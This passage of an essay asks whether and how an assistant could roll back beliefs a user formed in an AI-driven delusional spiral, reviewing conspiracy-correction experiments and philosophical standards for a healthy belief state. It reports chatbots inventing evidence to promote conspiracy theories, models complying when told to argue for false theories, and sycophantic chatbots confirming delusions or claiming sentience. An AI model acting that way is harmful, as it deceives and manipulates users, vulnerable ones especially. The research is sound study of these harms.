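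Her suspicion is also an impression of a person, and the evidence about such impressions is less clear. In *Did he or didn't he?*, participants read 27 statements about a man named John. One statement was false, for example that he'd had an affair with his best friend's wife, and some participants later read a retraction of it. Three experiments of this kind produced only mixed evidence that the retracted statement still affected what people thought of him.

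A correction can also change a belief without changing the attitudes and feelings that came with it. *As a matter of fact, facts don't always matter* (2026), a dissertation from Amsterdam, concludes that corrections can debunk a claim but often do little to change attitudes and intentions. In another dissertation, Miketta found that debriefings didn't undo the effects of experiments that had threatened people's self-image, which lasted a day or longer. The woman might accept that her neighbour can't hear her phone calls and still feel uneasy whenever she passes him.

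Even a successful correction may not last. *The Effect of Correcting Neuromyths on Students' and Teachers' Later Reasoning* cites earlier research in which the effect of refutations on beliefs had faded after a month. If an assistant checked a user's belief the next morning and recorded it as corrected, the record could be out of date by the time the assistant relied on it.

### Conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

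Most of these experiments gave everyone the same correction. A chatbot can respond to each person's own reasons, and this seems to help. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and say what had convinced them. A chatbot then argued against those reasons. Across two experiments with 2,190 participants, belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

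To find out why it works, the same three researchers later ran two experiments with 2,193 participants in all, changing one feature of the conversation at a time (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026, *Just the Facts*). In the first experiment, the ordinary version of the conversation lowered belief from 80.5 to 69.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 (d = 0.54). In the second, belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a drop of 1.4 among people who talked to the chatbot about something else (d = 0.88 for the difference).

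When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or arguments, the drop shrank to 3.8 points. Nothing else they changed made a clear difference. The conversations worked about as well when participants knew the AI would try to change their minds, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when the replies were half as long. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so some of these features may still matter a little. A single tailored message did nearly as well as a conversation, with a drop of 11.8 points compared with 14.6. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes another experiment, which found that the effect doesn't depend on whether people think they are talking to a machine or a human.

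These effects are large for a short conversation, but they don't amount to restoring a belief. On average, participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards, with a mean of 66 or more. Of those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 17% in the first experiment and 23% in the second ended below it. No one measured what participants believed before they first came across the theory, so their later beliefs can't be compared with their original ones.

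If facts are mainly what change people's beliefs, an assistant is at a disadvantage with the woman, because it has hardly any facts about her neighbour. The nearest comparison is *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), a study of conspiracy theories that were only a few days old. The researchers recruited 472 people with conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 with such views about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

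Conversations of about seven minutes lowered belief by 7.0 points for Trump and 7.5 for Kirk, compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic (d = 0.38 and 0.37). They also lowered belief more than a list of checked facts did. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump. In those conversations, the chatbot used fewer facts than it does against older theories and more often said that it was too early to be sure. An honest assistant could say something similar about the neighbour, and the results suggest that people will move some way towards suspending judgement without proof of the opposite.

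The conversations increased trust in the official account of Kirk's murder, but not in that of the attempt on Trump. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the chatbot wrongly claimed that nobody had murdered him, presumably because its training data ended before his death. An assistant that corrects a user's beliefs about recent events can easily give the user a new false belief.

Later surveys gave mixed results. Two months after the first study, 270 of the believers answered questions about a second attempt on Trump's life. Those who'd had the corrective conversation had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would be hidden from most people. A month after the second study, 872 believers answered questions about a shooting at a church in Michigan, and the conversation had made no difference to their views of it (−0.5 points, 95% confidence interval −3.3 to 2.4). Those who'd had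 the conversation endorsed other popular conspiracy theories slightly less, by 3.3 points, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned. Because these surveys covered new events and other theories, they don't measure how long the original correction lasted.

An assistant that regularly corrects a user's beliefs could also leave her less able to correct them herself. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged over a month whether news items were real or fake. Discussing an item with a chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without the chatbot was 15.3% lower than at the start. The sample was small, and each test had only a few items.

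### Misleading people and then correcting them

To test restoration properly, researchers have to know what someone believed before they were misled. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four studies, 3,996 participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. In most of the studies, it was allowed to make up evidence.

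Participants whose chatbot had argued for the theory then received a correction in two parts. They read that the AI might have given them false information, and a second chatbot, which had the transcript of the first conversation, rebutted the false claims one by one. The results of the first two studies, in points on the scale, were as follows:

| Change from the starting level | GPT-4o without safeguards (1,092 people) | Standard GPT-4o (814 people) |
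|---|---|---|
| After arguments for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After the correction that followed | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| After arguments against the theory only | −12.1 | −12.9 |

In the first study, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points on average, which took people below where they had started. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour began at 49, rose to 99 after the first chatbot, and fell to 10 after the correction.

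This differs from the firefighter experiments, where people's beliefs did not return all the way to where they started. The most likely reason is that the second chatbot both withdrew the false evidence and argued against it, like the ready-made opposing case that Siebert and Siebert found most effective. We would also expect the overshoot under the Darwiche–Pearl postulates when someone who had no view accepts a correction. Participants may also have reasoned that a theory must be weak if an AI had to invent evidence for it, or they may have wanted to show that they would not be fooled again.

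However, the corrected participants ended with more belief in the theory than people who heard only arguments against it. Under Darwiche and Pearl's second postulate, both groups should end up with the same beliefs. In the first study, participants who heard only the case against the theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, and those who had been misled first ended about six points higher than that. In the second study, the difference was nearly ten points. The comparison is rough, because the correcting chatbot had a narrower task than the one that argued against the theory from the start, and because the postulate is about full beliefs, not degrees of confidence. But it suggests that the false conversation still had some effect after the correction, which we would miss if we compared participants' final beliefs only with their starting level.

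For most of these participants the overshoot was an improvement, since 91% of the theories they named were false. It might not be an improvement for the woman, who started out unsure about a theory that nobody has checked. As with the averages for Belief Versioning, even if the average result was close to the starting level, some people could have ended far above or below it.

In a third study, with 818 participants, researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Belief in the theory still rose by 4.6 points. The instruction cut the increase by about two-thirds, partly because the chatbot sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. Only 5.9% of the checkable claims it made for the theory were clearly false. Most of what misled people was true but selective or lacking context, so an assistant correcting its earlier claims would have to supply what it had left out as well as list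 its false statements.

Models also differ greatly in how readily they mislead. In the fourth study, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for it. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and lowered belief in it by 14 points. Corrections again reversed the effect of the misleading conversations.

### Weeks of conversation, and delusions

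Participants in these studies typically sent the misleading chatbot four or five messages over five to ten minutes, whereas the woman has been talking to her assistant most evenings for six weeks. Participants received the correction right after the chat and gave their final rating right after that, so the results don't show whether the correction lasted even a day.

The older experiments give some reason to expect that her belief would be harder to correct. She has had far more time to think of explanations, and in the firefighter study a single written explanation made a belief more likely to survive. She may also have stopped speaking to her neighbour, or told her sister about him, and would have to admit she was wrong. But even strongly committed people seem to be persuadable. In *Just the Facts*, belief also fell among the most convinced participants and among those whose friends and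 family largely agreed with them. Among people who considered their theory very important to how they understood the world, it still fell by 8 points on average.

Her relationship with the assistant could make her easier or harder to persuade. Across the four studies in which chatbots argued for or against a theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, while people who used it often were harder. Someone in a long delusional spiral probably both trusts AI and uses it often.

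None of the experiments with chatbots described here set out to recruit people with delusions, and a chatbot has less to draw on when correcting a delusion about a neighbour than when correcting a conspiracy theory. Many people believe the moon landing was a hoax, and there are decades of published rebuttals of that theory, but nobody has written a rebuttal of one woman's belief that a particular man is watching her. Learning that the source is unreliable may not be enough to correct a delusion, since Eugene Torres kept spiralling after he had begun to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy.

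Researchers can't ethically induce a delusional spiral to see whether they can reverse it. They could follow regular users who agree to rate some of their beliefs from the beginning, offer a correction to some of those whose beliefs drift, and months later compare them with those who weren't offered one. One of the corrections should show people what they themselves used to think, as a rollback would have to. In the experiments above, people learned that their evidence was false or heard arguments against their belief, but nobody tried reminding them of their earlier views.

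## What would count as a healthy belief state

Reminding the woman what she used to think about her neighbour helps her only if her earlier belief state was better than her present one, and an earlier state isn't necessarily better. A rollback therefore needs a standard for choosing which state to restore. Belief Versioning uses uncertainty as its standard. Logicians, philosophers and psychiatrists have proposed others, which lead to different choices even in ordinary cases.

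Four people can help test a definition of a healthy belief state. A geography teacher is certain, correctly, that the Earth is round. The woman in week six is certain that her neighbour is spying. Suppose here that he is innocent, so she has a delusion, though a consistent one. A historian believes each claim in her new book, but also believes that the book contains an error somewhere, because reviewers found mistakes in her earlier ones. A tenant is right that his landlord owes him money, but he is sure of it only because a chatbot told him so, and the chatbot would have agreed with anything he said.

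Most people would say that the teacher and the historian are fine, that the woman isn't, and that the tenant has been lucky.

### Consistency and the historian's preface

AGM requires consistency, and there is a good argument for requiring it of pairs of beliefs. In this argument, a true belief scores R, a false belief scores −W, and suspending judgement scores 0. W is larger than R because we want to avoid error more than we want to gain truths. Someone who believes two claims that can't both be true scores R − W if one is true and −2W if neither is. Both scores are below 0, so she would do better to suspend judgement on both claims, whatever the facts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out this argument and shows that it fails for large sets of beliefs.

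The historian has such a set. Suppose her book makes 300 independent claims and she has a credence of 0.99 in each. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she should be about 95% sure that the book contains an error. But the 300 claims and "at least one of these is false" can't all be true. She can expect 297 of the claims to be true and 3 to be false, so with R = 1 and W = 4, believing all 300 has an expected score of 297 − 12 = 285, compared with 0 for suspending judgement on the whole book.

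Making her beliefs consistent would make them worse. She could stop believing that the book contains an error, although she has excellent evidence that it does. Or she could stop believing one claim, say the 17th. But her belief in the other 299 claims, together with her belief that the book contains an error, would then imply that the 17th is false, and she has no evidence for that.

Makinson described this problem in *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), twenty years before he helped to found AGM. He tentatively concluded that each of the preface's author's beliefs is rational but the whole set isn't, so she must change the set to make it rational. He called this implication "perhaps unwelcome". In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and proposed criteria for when someone may reasonably keep them.

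Contradictions can still be worth pointing out. If the historian gives two dates for the same battle, she should look up the date. But an assistant that restored her beliefs to their last consistent state would take her back to before she wrote the preface, when she hadn't yet admitted that she makes mistakes. The same assistant would leave the woman's beliefs about her neighbour alone, because they are consistent.

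### Uncertainty against accuracy

Uncertainty is an attractive standard because an assistant could apply it without finding out what the neighbour is doing. Doubt also keeps people open to correction. In the simulations of Chandra and colleagues, each observation against spying divides the user's odds on it by 1.5. Someone with a credence of 0.99 needs 12 such observations to fall below 0.5, and someone with a credence of 0.9999 needs 23. Bayes' rule can't lower a credence of exactly 1. This is a good reason to avoid absolute certainty, but it doesn't show that 0.99 is too high.

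Accuracy gives very different results. A common way to measure it is the Brier penalty, the square of the distance between a credence p and the truth. The penalty is (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false. For one yes-or-no question, the two measures compare like this:

| Belief state | Entropy (bits) | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Credence of 0.99 in a truth | 0.08 | 0.0001 |
| Credence of 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
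| Credence of 0.99 in a falsehood | 0.08 | 0.98 |

A credence of 0.5 in a truth is better than a credence of 0.99 if high entropy is healthy, but much worse if accuracy is. Entropy also doesn't distinguish the teacher from the woman, since it is the same in the first and last rows.

Beaumaster and Schrater's own system has this conflict. Their health score is highest at a credence of 0.5, but a mean of 0.5 fails their learning preservation criterion, so the system would fail its own test if every user had the best possible health score. It is hard to see why permanent doubt should count as healthy if it doesn't count as learning.

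Judging belief states by accuracy gives plausible results for the teacher, the woman and the historian. The historian can expect a total penalty of about 3 for her 300 claims, compared with 75 if she had a credence of 0.5 in each.

Choosing a snapshot by its accuracy, however, requires someone to judge what the facts are. The Brier penalty is strictly proper, so each person expects the lowest penalty from the credence she already has. Someone with a credence of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 if she keeps it, 0.25 if she moves to 0.5, and 0.30 if she moves to 1. She therefore always expects a rollback to make her less accurate. The woman, at 0.99, expects a penalty of about 0.01 if she stays there and 0.25 if she moves to 0.5.

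An assistant with its own credence q that the neighbour is spying would calculate her expected penalty at any credence x as

(x − q)² + q(1 − q)

It should therefore prefer whichever of her belief states is closer to q. A rollback from 0.99 to 0.5 looks like an improvement if q is below 0.745 and a mistake if q is above it. An assistant with no view about the neighbour can't make this comparison.

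Calibration does not fully avoid the problem. People are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims to which they give a credence of 0.7 are true. This tests a person's judgement in general, so we could apply it to someone whose latest belief nobody has checked. But somebody must have checked many of the person's other beliefs, and a woman who is well calibrated about trains and the weather can still be wrong about her neighbour. Calibration is also compatible with ignorance, since someone who gives a credence of 0.5 to every claim in a quiz is perfectly calibrated if half of the claims are true.

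An overall accuracy score has a similar weakness, because one delusion hardly affects the average of thousands of beliefs. We could give more weight to important beliefs, but Ben Levinstein points out that a belief's importance can depend on the facts. The neighbour's working hours matter a lot if he is spying but very little otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levinstein proved that the score is no longer strictly proper when the weights vary in this way.

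### Good reasons and sound processes

The tenant scores as well as the teacher on accuracy, although he would have been just as sure if his landlord had owed him nothing. To explain what is wrong with his belief, we have to ask what supports it or how he came to hold it.

If a healthy belief is one with good reasons behind it, the teacher can be as certain as she likes, because her evidence is overwhelming. The historian has sources to support each claim and past experience to support the preface. The tenant has only a flatterer's word. The woman's case depends on what we count as her evidence. Chandra and colleagues' naive user draws the right conclusion from what she hears, because she has no reason to doubt the chatbot. We can call her reasons bad only if we know that the chatbot selected or invented its reports.

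Researchers have begun to score conversations by whether the beliefs in them are supported instead of whether they are true. In *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran 27 conversations with nine simulated users and had language models rate how strongly the chatbot endorsed unsupported beliefs. An intervention called periodic grounding lowered the rating by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4, compared with no intervention. They found no clear difference between periodic grounding and giving the chatbot a safety-minded persona once. The study is a small pilot without real users, and its ratings still depend on how the language models judge whether a belief is supported.

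By the process standard, a belief is healthy if it was formed in a way that tends to produce true beliefs. This standard explains the tenant's case well. Constant flattery made about half of Konigsberg's naive users certain of something false, so a user whom it makes certain of the truth is right largely by luck.

The process has to include the chatbot, because careful reasoning by the user alone doesn't make the process sound. *The Dynamics of Delusion* gives some idea of where real conversations go wrong. In its statistical model, users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting influence on them. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. These patterns in time don't prove causation, but they suggest an assistant should check its own side of the conversation first.

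The process standard has a well-known weakness that philosophers call the generality problem. We can describe what the tenant did as asking a chatbot, which may be a fairly reliable way to find things out, or as asking a chatbot that agrees with everything, which isn't. Both descriptions are correct, so the verdict depends on which one we use.

The origin of a belief may also stop mattering. If the tenant reads his lease tomorrow and finds the clause that entitles him to the money, his belief is healthy, even though flattery started it. A belief's health depends on the process that sustains it now, and the tenant now holds his belief because of what the lease says. Rolling his beliefs back to the day before he spoke to the chatbot would remove a true belief that he can now justify.

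### What the user would endorse

Another approach is to let people judge their own beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applies something like this to values. It treats people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Later regret is one sign of the last two. For example, some users who had sent AI-written messages came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

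Applied to beliefs, this would mean a belief is healthy if the person endorses it on reflection. An assistant wouldn't have to impose its own opinions, which is an advantage when the belief is about God or the purpose of someone's life. The teacher and the historian would easily meet this standard.

But the woman also endorses her belief, and she has reflected on it for six weeks. Her approval of the conversation would also be weak evidence that her belief is healthy. In the feedback that Sharma and colleagues studied, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

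We could instead ask what the woman would endorse if she knew how the chatbot produced its replies. The tenant would probably become less sure if he knew this, but she might not, since Eugene Torres kept spiralling after he began to suspect sycophancy. If we also imagine that she knows everything relevant, including what her neighbour does all night, she will surely give up the belief, but then we are judging her by accuracy again.

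### Delusions and everyday functioning

The DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, contains two definitions of an unhealthy belief. Its glossary defines a delusion as a false belief, based on incorrect inference, that a person holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. This definition exempts beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith. The chapter on psychotic disorders describes delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence, and doesn't require them to be false.

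The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists objections to these definitions. A belief could have every other mark of a delusion and happen to be true, as the woman's would be if her neighbour had been spying all along. Many delusions can't be disproved in practice. And if shared beliefs are exempt, a group can't have a delusion together. This last problem could easily arise with chatbots. If enough people who believe their chatbot has awakened find each other online, they may count as a subculture, and their belief would no longer be a delusion under the glossary's definition.

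In *What Makes a Belief Delusional?*, Bortolotti, Gunn and Sullivan-Bissett separate the epistemic features in definitions of delusion, such as falsity and poor support, from psychological ones, such as harm. *Epistemic definitions of delusion and confabulation*, on The Brains Blog, argues that epistemic faults alone can't distinguish delusions from other beliefs, because ordinary thinking has similar faults.

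This makes it appealing to judge a belief by how well the person lives with it. Doctors usually diagnose delusions when someone has stopped sleeping properly, withdrawn from other people or become unable to work. An assistant could ask the woman about her sleep without judging whether her belief about her neighbour is true.

But some people live well with delusions. Bortolotti (2015), in *Epistemic Benefits of Elaborated and Systematized Delusions in Schizophrenia*, describes Simon, a lawyer whose colleagues threatened him with a malpractice suit. He prayed over an open Bible, found that candle wax had marked certain words, and concluded that God had given him a special status. His family life and career don't seem to have suffered much. Judging health by functioning would make Simon healthy and someone who can't sleep after learning that she is seriously ill unhealthy.

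Bortolotti doesn't conclude that such delusions are good, but she argues that some are "epistemically innocent". A delusion qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- Epistemic benefit: it gives this person, at this time, a significant benefit for acquiring or using knowledge.
- No alternatives: no other belief available to the person at that time would give the same benefit.

Bortolotti's argument is about schizophrenia. Before a delusion forms, trivial events can seem full of significance that the person can't explain. The resulting anxiety takes up their attention and disrupts ordinary learning. A delusion explains these experiences, which frees attention and lets learning resume. Less bizarre explanations may not be available to the person. In one study she cites, three quarters of patients could think of no alternative to their delusion. She accepts that a delusion usually does more harm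 than good, partly because it then shapes how the person interprets everything new.

This complicates the view that uncertainty is healthy, because Bortolotti describes the most uncertain stage as unbearable. A system that returned someone to that stage would remove their only explanation for frightening experiences without offering another. She also reports that well-being tends to fall as people lose conviction in their delusions, and that suicide rates are highest in the first few years of a psychotic illness. The woman's situation differs because the night shifts give her an ordinary explanation for the lights. Even so, an assistant that weakens a belief should consider what purpose the belief served for the person.

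Psychologists have a related dispute about milder errors. In 1988 Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that most mentally healthy people somewhat overrate themselves, their control over events and their future, and that these "positive illusions" help them be happy and productive. Randall Colvin and Jack Block replied in 1994 that the evidence didn't show this. One of their objections was that many of the studies had no independent measure of what the participants were really like, so the participants' high opinions of themselves could have been correct.

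If Taylor and Brown are right, making all of someone's beliefs accurate could harm her. Bortolotti thinks it is too simple to describe such cases as a trade of truth for comfort, because someone who is less anxious may also learn more.

### Seven standards compared

These are the verdicts on the four people:

| Standard | Teacher | Woman | Historian | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Healthy | Healthy | Unhealthy | Healthy |
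| Uncertainty | Unhealthy | Unhealthy | Depends on the measure | Unhealthy |
| Accuracy | Healthy | Unhealthy | Healthy | Healthy |
| Good reasons | Healthy | Unhealthy, if invented evidence doesn't count | Healthy | Unhealthy |
| Sound process | Healthy | Unhealthy | Healthy | Unhealthy |
| Endorsement | Healthy | Healthy, unless better information changes her mind | Healthy | Depends on what he knows |
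| Functioning | Healthy | Depends on her life | Healthy | Healthy so far |

The historian's uncertainty depends on whether we measure it for a single claim or for the whole book. Each claim has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, but 300 independent claims add up to about 24 bits.

The standards of good reasons and a sound process fit the intuitive verdicts best, but they also most require information about where a belief came from. A snapshot that contains only the woman's credence lacks this information, so nobody could use either standard to decide whether it is worth restoring.

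### Warning signs in real conversations

Researchers who study chat logs have had to turn ideas like these into instructions for coders. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They developed 28 codes and used a language model to apply them. On the chatbot's side, the codes include:

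- giving the user's ideas grand or historic significance (37.5% of chatbot messages)
- claiming or implying that it is sentient (21.2%)
- explaining away evidence against the user's view
- claiming to understand the user as nobody else does
- expressing love or friendship.

The codes for users include endorsing a delusion, treating the chatbot as a person, and saying they feel isolated. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long on average.

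An assistant could check for several of these signs without knowing whether the user is right. But Moore and colleagues chose the codes to describe people who had already been harmed, and they warn that the codes can't be used to tell delusional chats from others. Lonely people and people with grand plans can talk to chatbots without becoming deluded.

The code for delusions does require a judgement about truth. It applies to ideas that are physically or logically impossible, or highly implausible "relative to shared reality". This definition works reasonably well for faster-than-light travel, which some participants thought they had discovered, but badly for the woman, because neighbours do sometimes spy. Even with this definition, trained raters often disagreed. *The Dynamics of Delusion* reports an agreement of 0.53 for users' messages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

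Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had similar difficulties with simulated users who brought up vaccines, UFOs and control of the weather. Their graders marked a reply as reinforcing a delusion if it treated a delusional premise as true or introduced pseudoscience, so they first had to decide which premises were delusional. The two human graders' scores across the eight coded behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41.

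Sharma and colleagues had a language model rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort the user's view of reality. It rated 0.076% as severe, meaning that the AI confirmed delusional beliefs or made up information. The most common cause of moderate or severe distortion was sycophantic validation, followed by false precision, in which the AI gives exact or confident answers to questions that nobody could answer from the evidence. The most common subject was what other people think or intend.

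That closely describes the woman's conversations and suggests a way to judge them. A chatbot is wrong to claim to be "100% certain" of a stranger's motives, even if its guess turns out to be right.

### Whether a standard can avoid judging truth

An assistant can apply four of the seven standards (consistency, uncertainty, endorsement and functioning) using only facts about the user. None of the four reliably distinguishes the teacher from the woman, because the woman could be as consistent, as certain and as content as the teacher. They differ in what their neighbours and planets are actually like, and in how they came to their beliefs.

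An assistant can check part of that second difference without knowing what the neighbour is doing, by asking whether it would have agreed with the woman if she had said the opposite. Botas and colleagues measure something similar when they test how far a model's answers shift with the user's opinion. If the assistant would have agreed either way, its agreement gave her no evidence, whether or not she is right.

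The same test works for the tenant. It doesn't detect an assistant that gives every user the same false answer, or a false belief that the woman got from her sister. It also doesn't show what she should believe instead. It can justify telling her that the assistant's agreement was worthless, but it can't justify treating a credence from week one as healthy.

### Religion and politics

A standard based on accuracy can't be neutral between people who disagree about the facts. An assistant that applies it to beliefs about vaccines will find more fault with people who think vaccines contain tracking devices than with people who don't. This isn't a flaw in the standard, because the evidence favors one side. The assistant can still apply the same rules of evidence to everyone, even if that means correcting one party's supporters more often than another's.

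But many political beliefs aren't purely factual. Researchers can investigate whether immigration has lowered wages in a town, though they may disagree about the answer. The belief that the country should admit fewer people also depends on what someone values, and the Brier penalty can't measure how far a value is from the truth. The DSM-5 counts a value judgement as a delusion only if it is too extreme to be credible, which leaves the psychiatrist to decide what is credible.

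Religious beliefs are even harder to assess. The severe cases Sharma and colleagues found include conversations in which the AI agreed that users were prophets or divine beings. To score these beliefs for accuracy, an assistant would need a view on whether God calls prophets. The DSM-5 avoids this question by exempting shared religious beliefs from its definition of delusion, but that makes the verdict depend on how many people hold the belief. Simon's Baptist friends presumably believed in revelation too, but they saw no meaning in the wax on his Bible.

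Neutrality is easier when judging what the assistant itself contributed. When a chatbot writes "CONFIRMED" to a man who thinks he is a prophet, a devout Baptist and an atheist can agree that it had no way to confirm this. The assistant could retract the confirmation without telling him that he isn't a prophet.

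## Whether an earlier belief state has authority over a later one

When an assistant retracts its own confirmation, the user still decides what to believe next. A rollback instead restores her earlier beliefs, from a time when she usually knew less. In week one, for example, the woman hadn't heard about her neighbour's night shifts. If knowing more were all that mattered, she should always keep her week-six beliefs. Philosophers have debated this since the 1980s, mostly by asking how far you should trust your future beliefs rather than your past ones.

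### Deferring to your future self

Bas van Fraassen gave a bold answer in *Belief and the Will* (1984). His principle, Reflection, says that if you suppose you will later have a certain credence in a claim, then on that supposition you should have the same credence now:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Cr₀ is your credence now, Cr₁ is your credence at some later time, and the vertical bar means "given that". It follows that your present credence should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. If the woman thinks in week one that she is equally likely to end up with a credence of 0.9 or 0.3, her credence should already be 0.6.

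Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) gives an example that makes it attractive to defer now to the beliefs you expect to hold later. An envelope on your desk contains your blood test results, and someone tells you that you will feel optimistic about your health once you have read them. You should be optimistic before you open it. Van Fraassen's *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995) argues from weather forecasts. If a forecaster announces at six in the evening that there is a 50% chance of rain, although by his own rules any data that could arrive overnight will bring the figure below 20% by morning, something is clearly wrong with his evening forecast.

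But Reflection has absurd consequences when you expect your judgment or memory to fail. In an example that David Christensen published in 1991, you are about to take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection requires you to be 99% sure of it now. William Talbott's example from the same year involves only ordinary forgetting. You are eating spaghetti, and you know that you will later forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection requires you to have a credence of 0.1 now that you are eating spaghetti.

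Van Fraassen has two replies to examples like the drug. The first is that opinions produced by hypnosis, torture or severe impairment aren't really yours, so the principle doesn't cover them. The second is that integrity requires you to commit yourself to changing your mind only for good reasons. Suppose scientists discover that a dietary deficiency makes people believe in materialism, and you know that your diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. You should make that commitment rather than predict your conversion as you might predict that your hair will turn grey. If the deficiency is too strong for you to keep the commitment, the first reply applies.

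Neither reply helps much in the woman's case. A commitment to reason well is worth making, but Eugene Torres's suspicions of his chatbot didn't protect him. She also isn't like someone under hypnosis, because she remembers, argues and answers objections. An assistant that treated her conclusions as not really hers could dismiss any opinion on the same grounds.

### What the earlier self would have accepted

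*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) limits the reflection principle to people who are certain that they will respond to new evidence by Bayes' rule and that this evidence will be true. A sycophantic chatbot can make the evidence false by inventing observations. Even if it only selects true observations, a naive user violates Bayes' rule by concluding more from them than she should.

Hardly anyone can be certain of both, so Briggs adds a version for everybody else:

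Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is how far you expect r, your later credence, to exceed the credence that your later evidence will support. In the flying drug example, D is so large that learning what you will believe should not change what you believe now.

This suggests that an assistant should restore an earlier belief only if the user's earlier self, told how the change came about, would not have deferred to the later self. Under this rule, a belief's age does not count in its favor, and the earlier self's judgment matters only for evaluating the change.

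Suppose the woman is at 0.5 in week one, and we ask what she would think if she learned that she will be at 0.95 in week six. She gives a 30% chance to the chatbot having manipulated her, in which case she would want to stay at 0.5. Otherwise she would accept 0.95. So D is 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.5) = 0.135, and her answer is

0.95 − 0.135 = 0.815

This is neither the snapshot nor her current credence. She doesn't fully defer to her later self, so the rule permits a rollback, but she wouldn't want one either. Her answer varies with the chance she gives to manipulation:

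| Chance of manipulation | Credence she would accept in week one | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | Current credence |
| 10% | 0.905 | Current credence |
| 30% | 0.815 | Current credence |
| 50% | 0.725 | Neither |
| 90% | 0.545 | Snapshot |
| 100% | 0.5 | Snapshot |

If an assistant can only restore the snapshot or do nothing, doing nothing has the lower expected Brier penalty unless the user thinks manipulation is more likely than not. The fact that her earlier self would not have deferred to her later one is not enough to justify restoring anything.

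The 30% depends on both her opinion of chatbots and how surprising her later certainty is. Suppose she starts by thinking there is a 10% chance of manipulation, and that manipulation would certainly take her to 0.95. If honest conversations would take her there 26% of the time, then arriving at 0.95 raises the chance of manipulation to 30%. If they would do so only 5% of the time, the chance of manipulation rises to 69%, and the credence she would accept falls to 0.64. Briggs similarly argues that, for a hypothesis that is hard to check, a later credence of 0.45 may well come from good evidence, but complete certainty probably comes from some mistake.

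All these figures are for someone who knows only that she will change her mind. An assistant with a transcript knows more, and an example from Patrick Maher, which Briggs works through, shows how much difference this can make. In it, your friend Persi is about to tell you how a coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, but he is so eloquent that you will believe him completely even if he is guessing. If you suppose that he will convince you it landed heads, you should now give heads a credence of 0.95. If you know that Persi talks faster when he is guessing, but not how fast he will talk this time, the answer is still 0.95. If you also suppose that he will talk fast, it is 0.5, and if you suppose instead that he will talk slowly, it is 1.

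In the woman's case, the transcript can serve as evidence about whether there was manipulation, as the speed of Persi's speech does here. The chance of manipulation is close to 100% if the transcript shows that the chatbot would have agreed with whatever she said, and close to zero if it shows that the chatbot passed on a fair selection of real observations.

Even when manipulation is certain, the snapshot isn't always the better state to restore. If the woman had known in week one that she would also hear about the night shifts, she would have wanted to end up at 0.33, where selective removal would leave her, rather than at the snapshot's 0.5.

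### An earlier self with bad judgement

In another, harder example from Briggs, you are an agnostic considering a PhD at William James University, where the professors all hold that people may choose what to believe. You expect that studying there would probably make you believe in God. How this should affect your present view depends on whether you see the university as a trap that would ruin your standards of evidence, an education in a kind of evidence you have been missing, or a mixture of the two.

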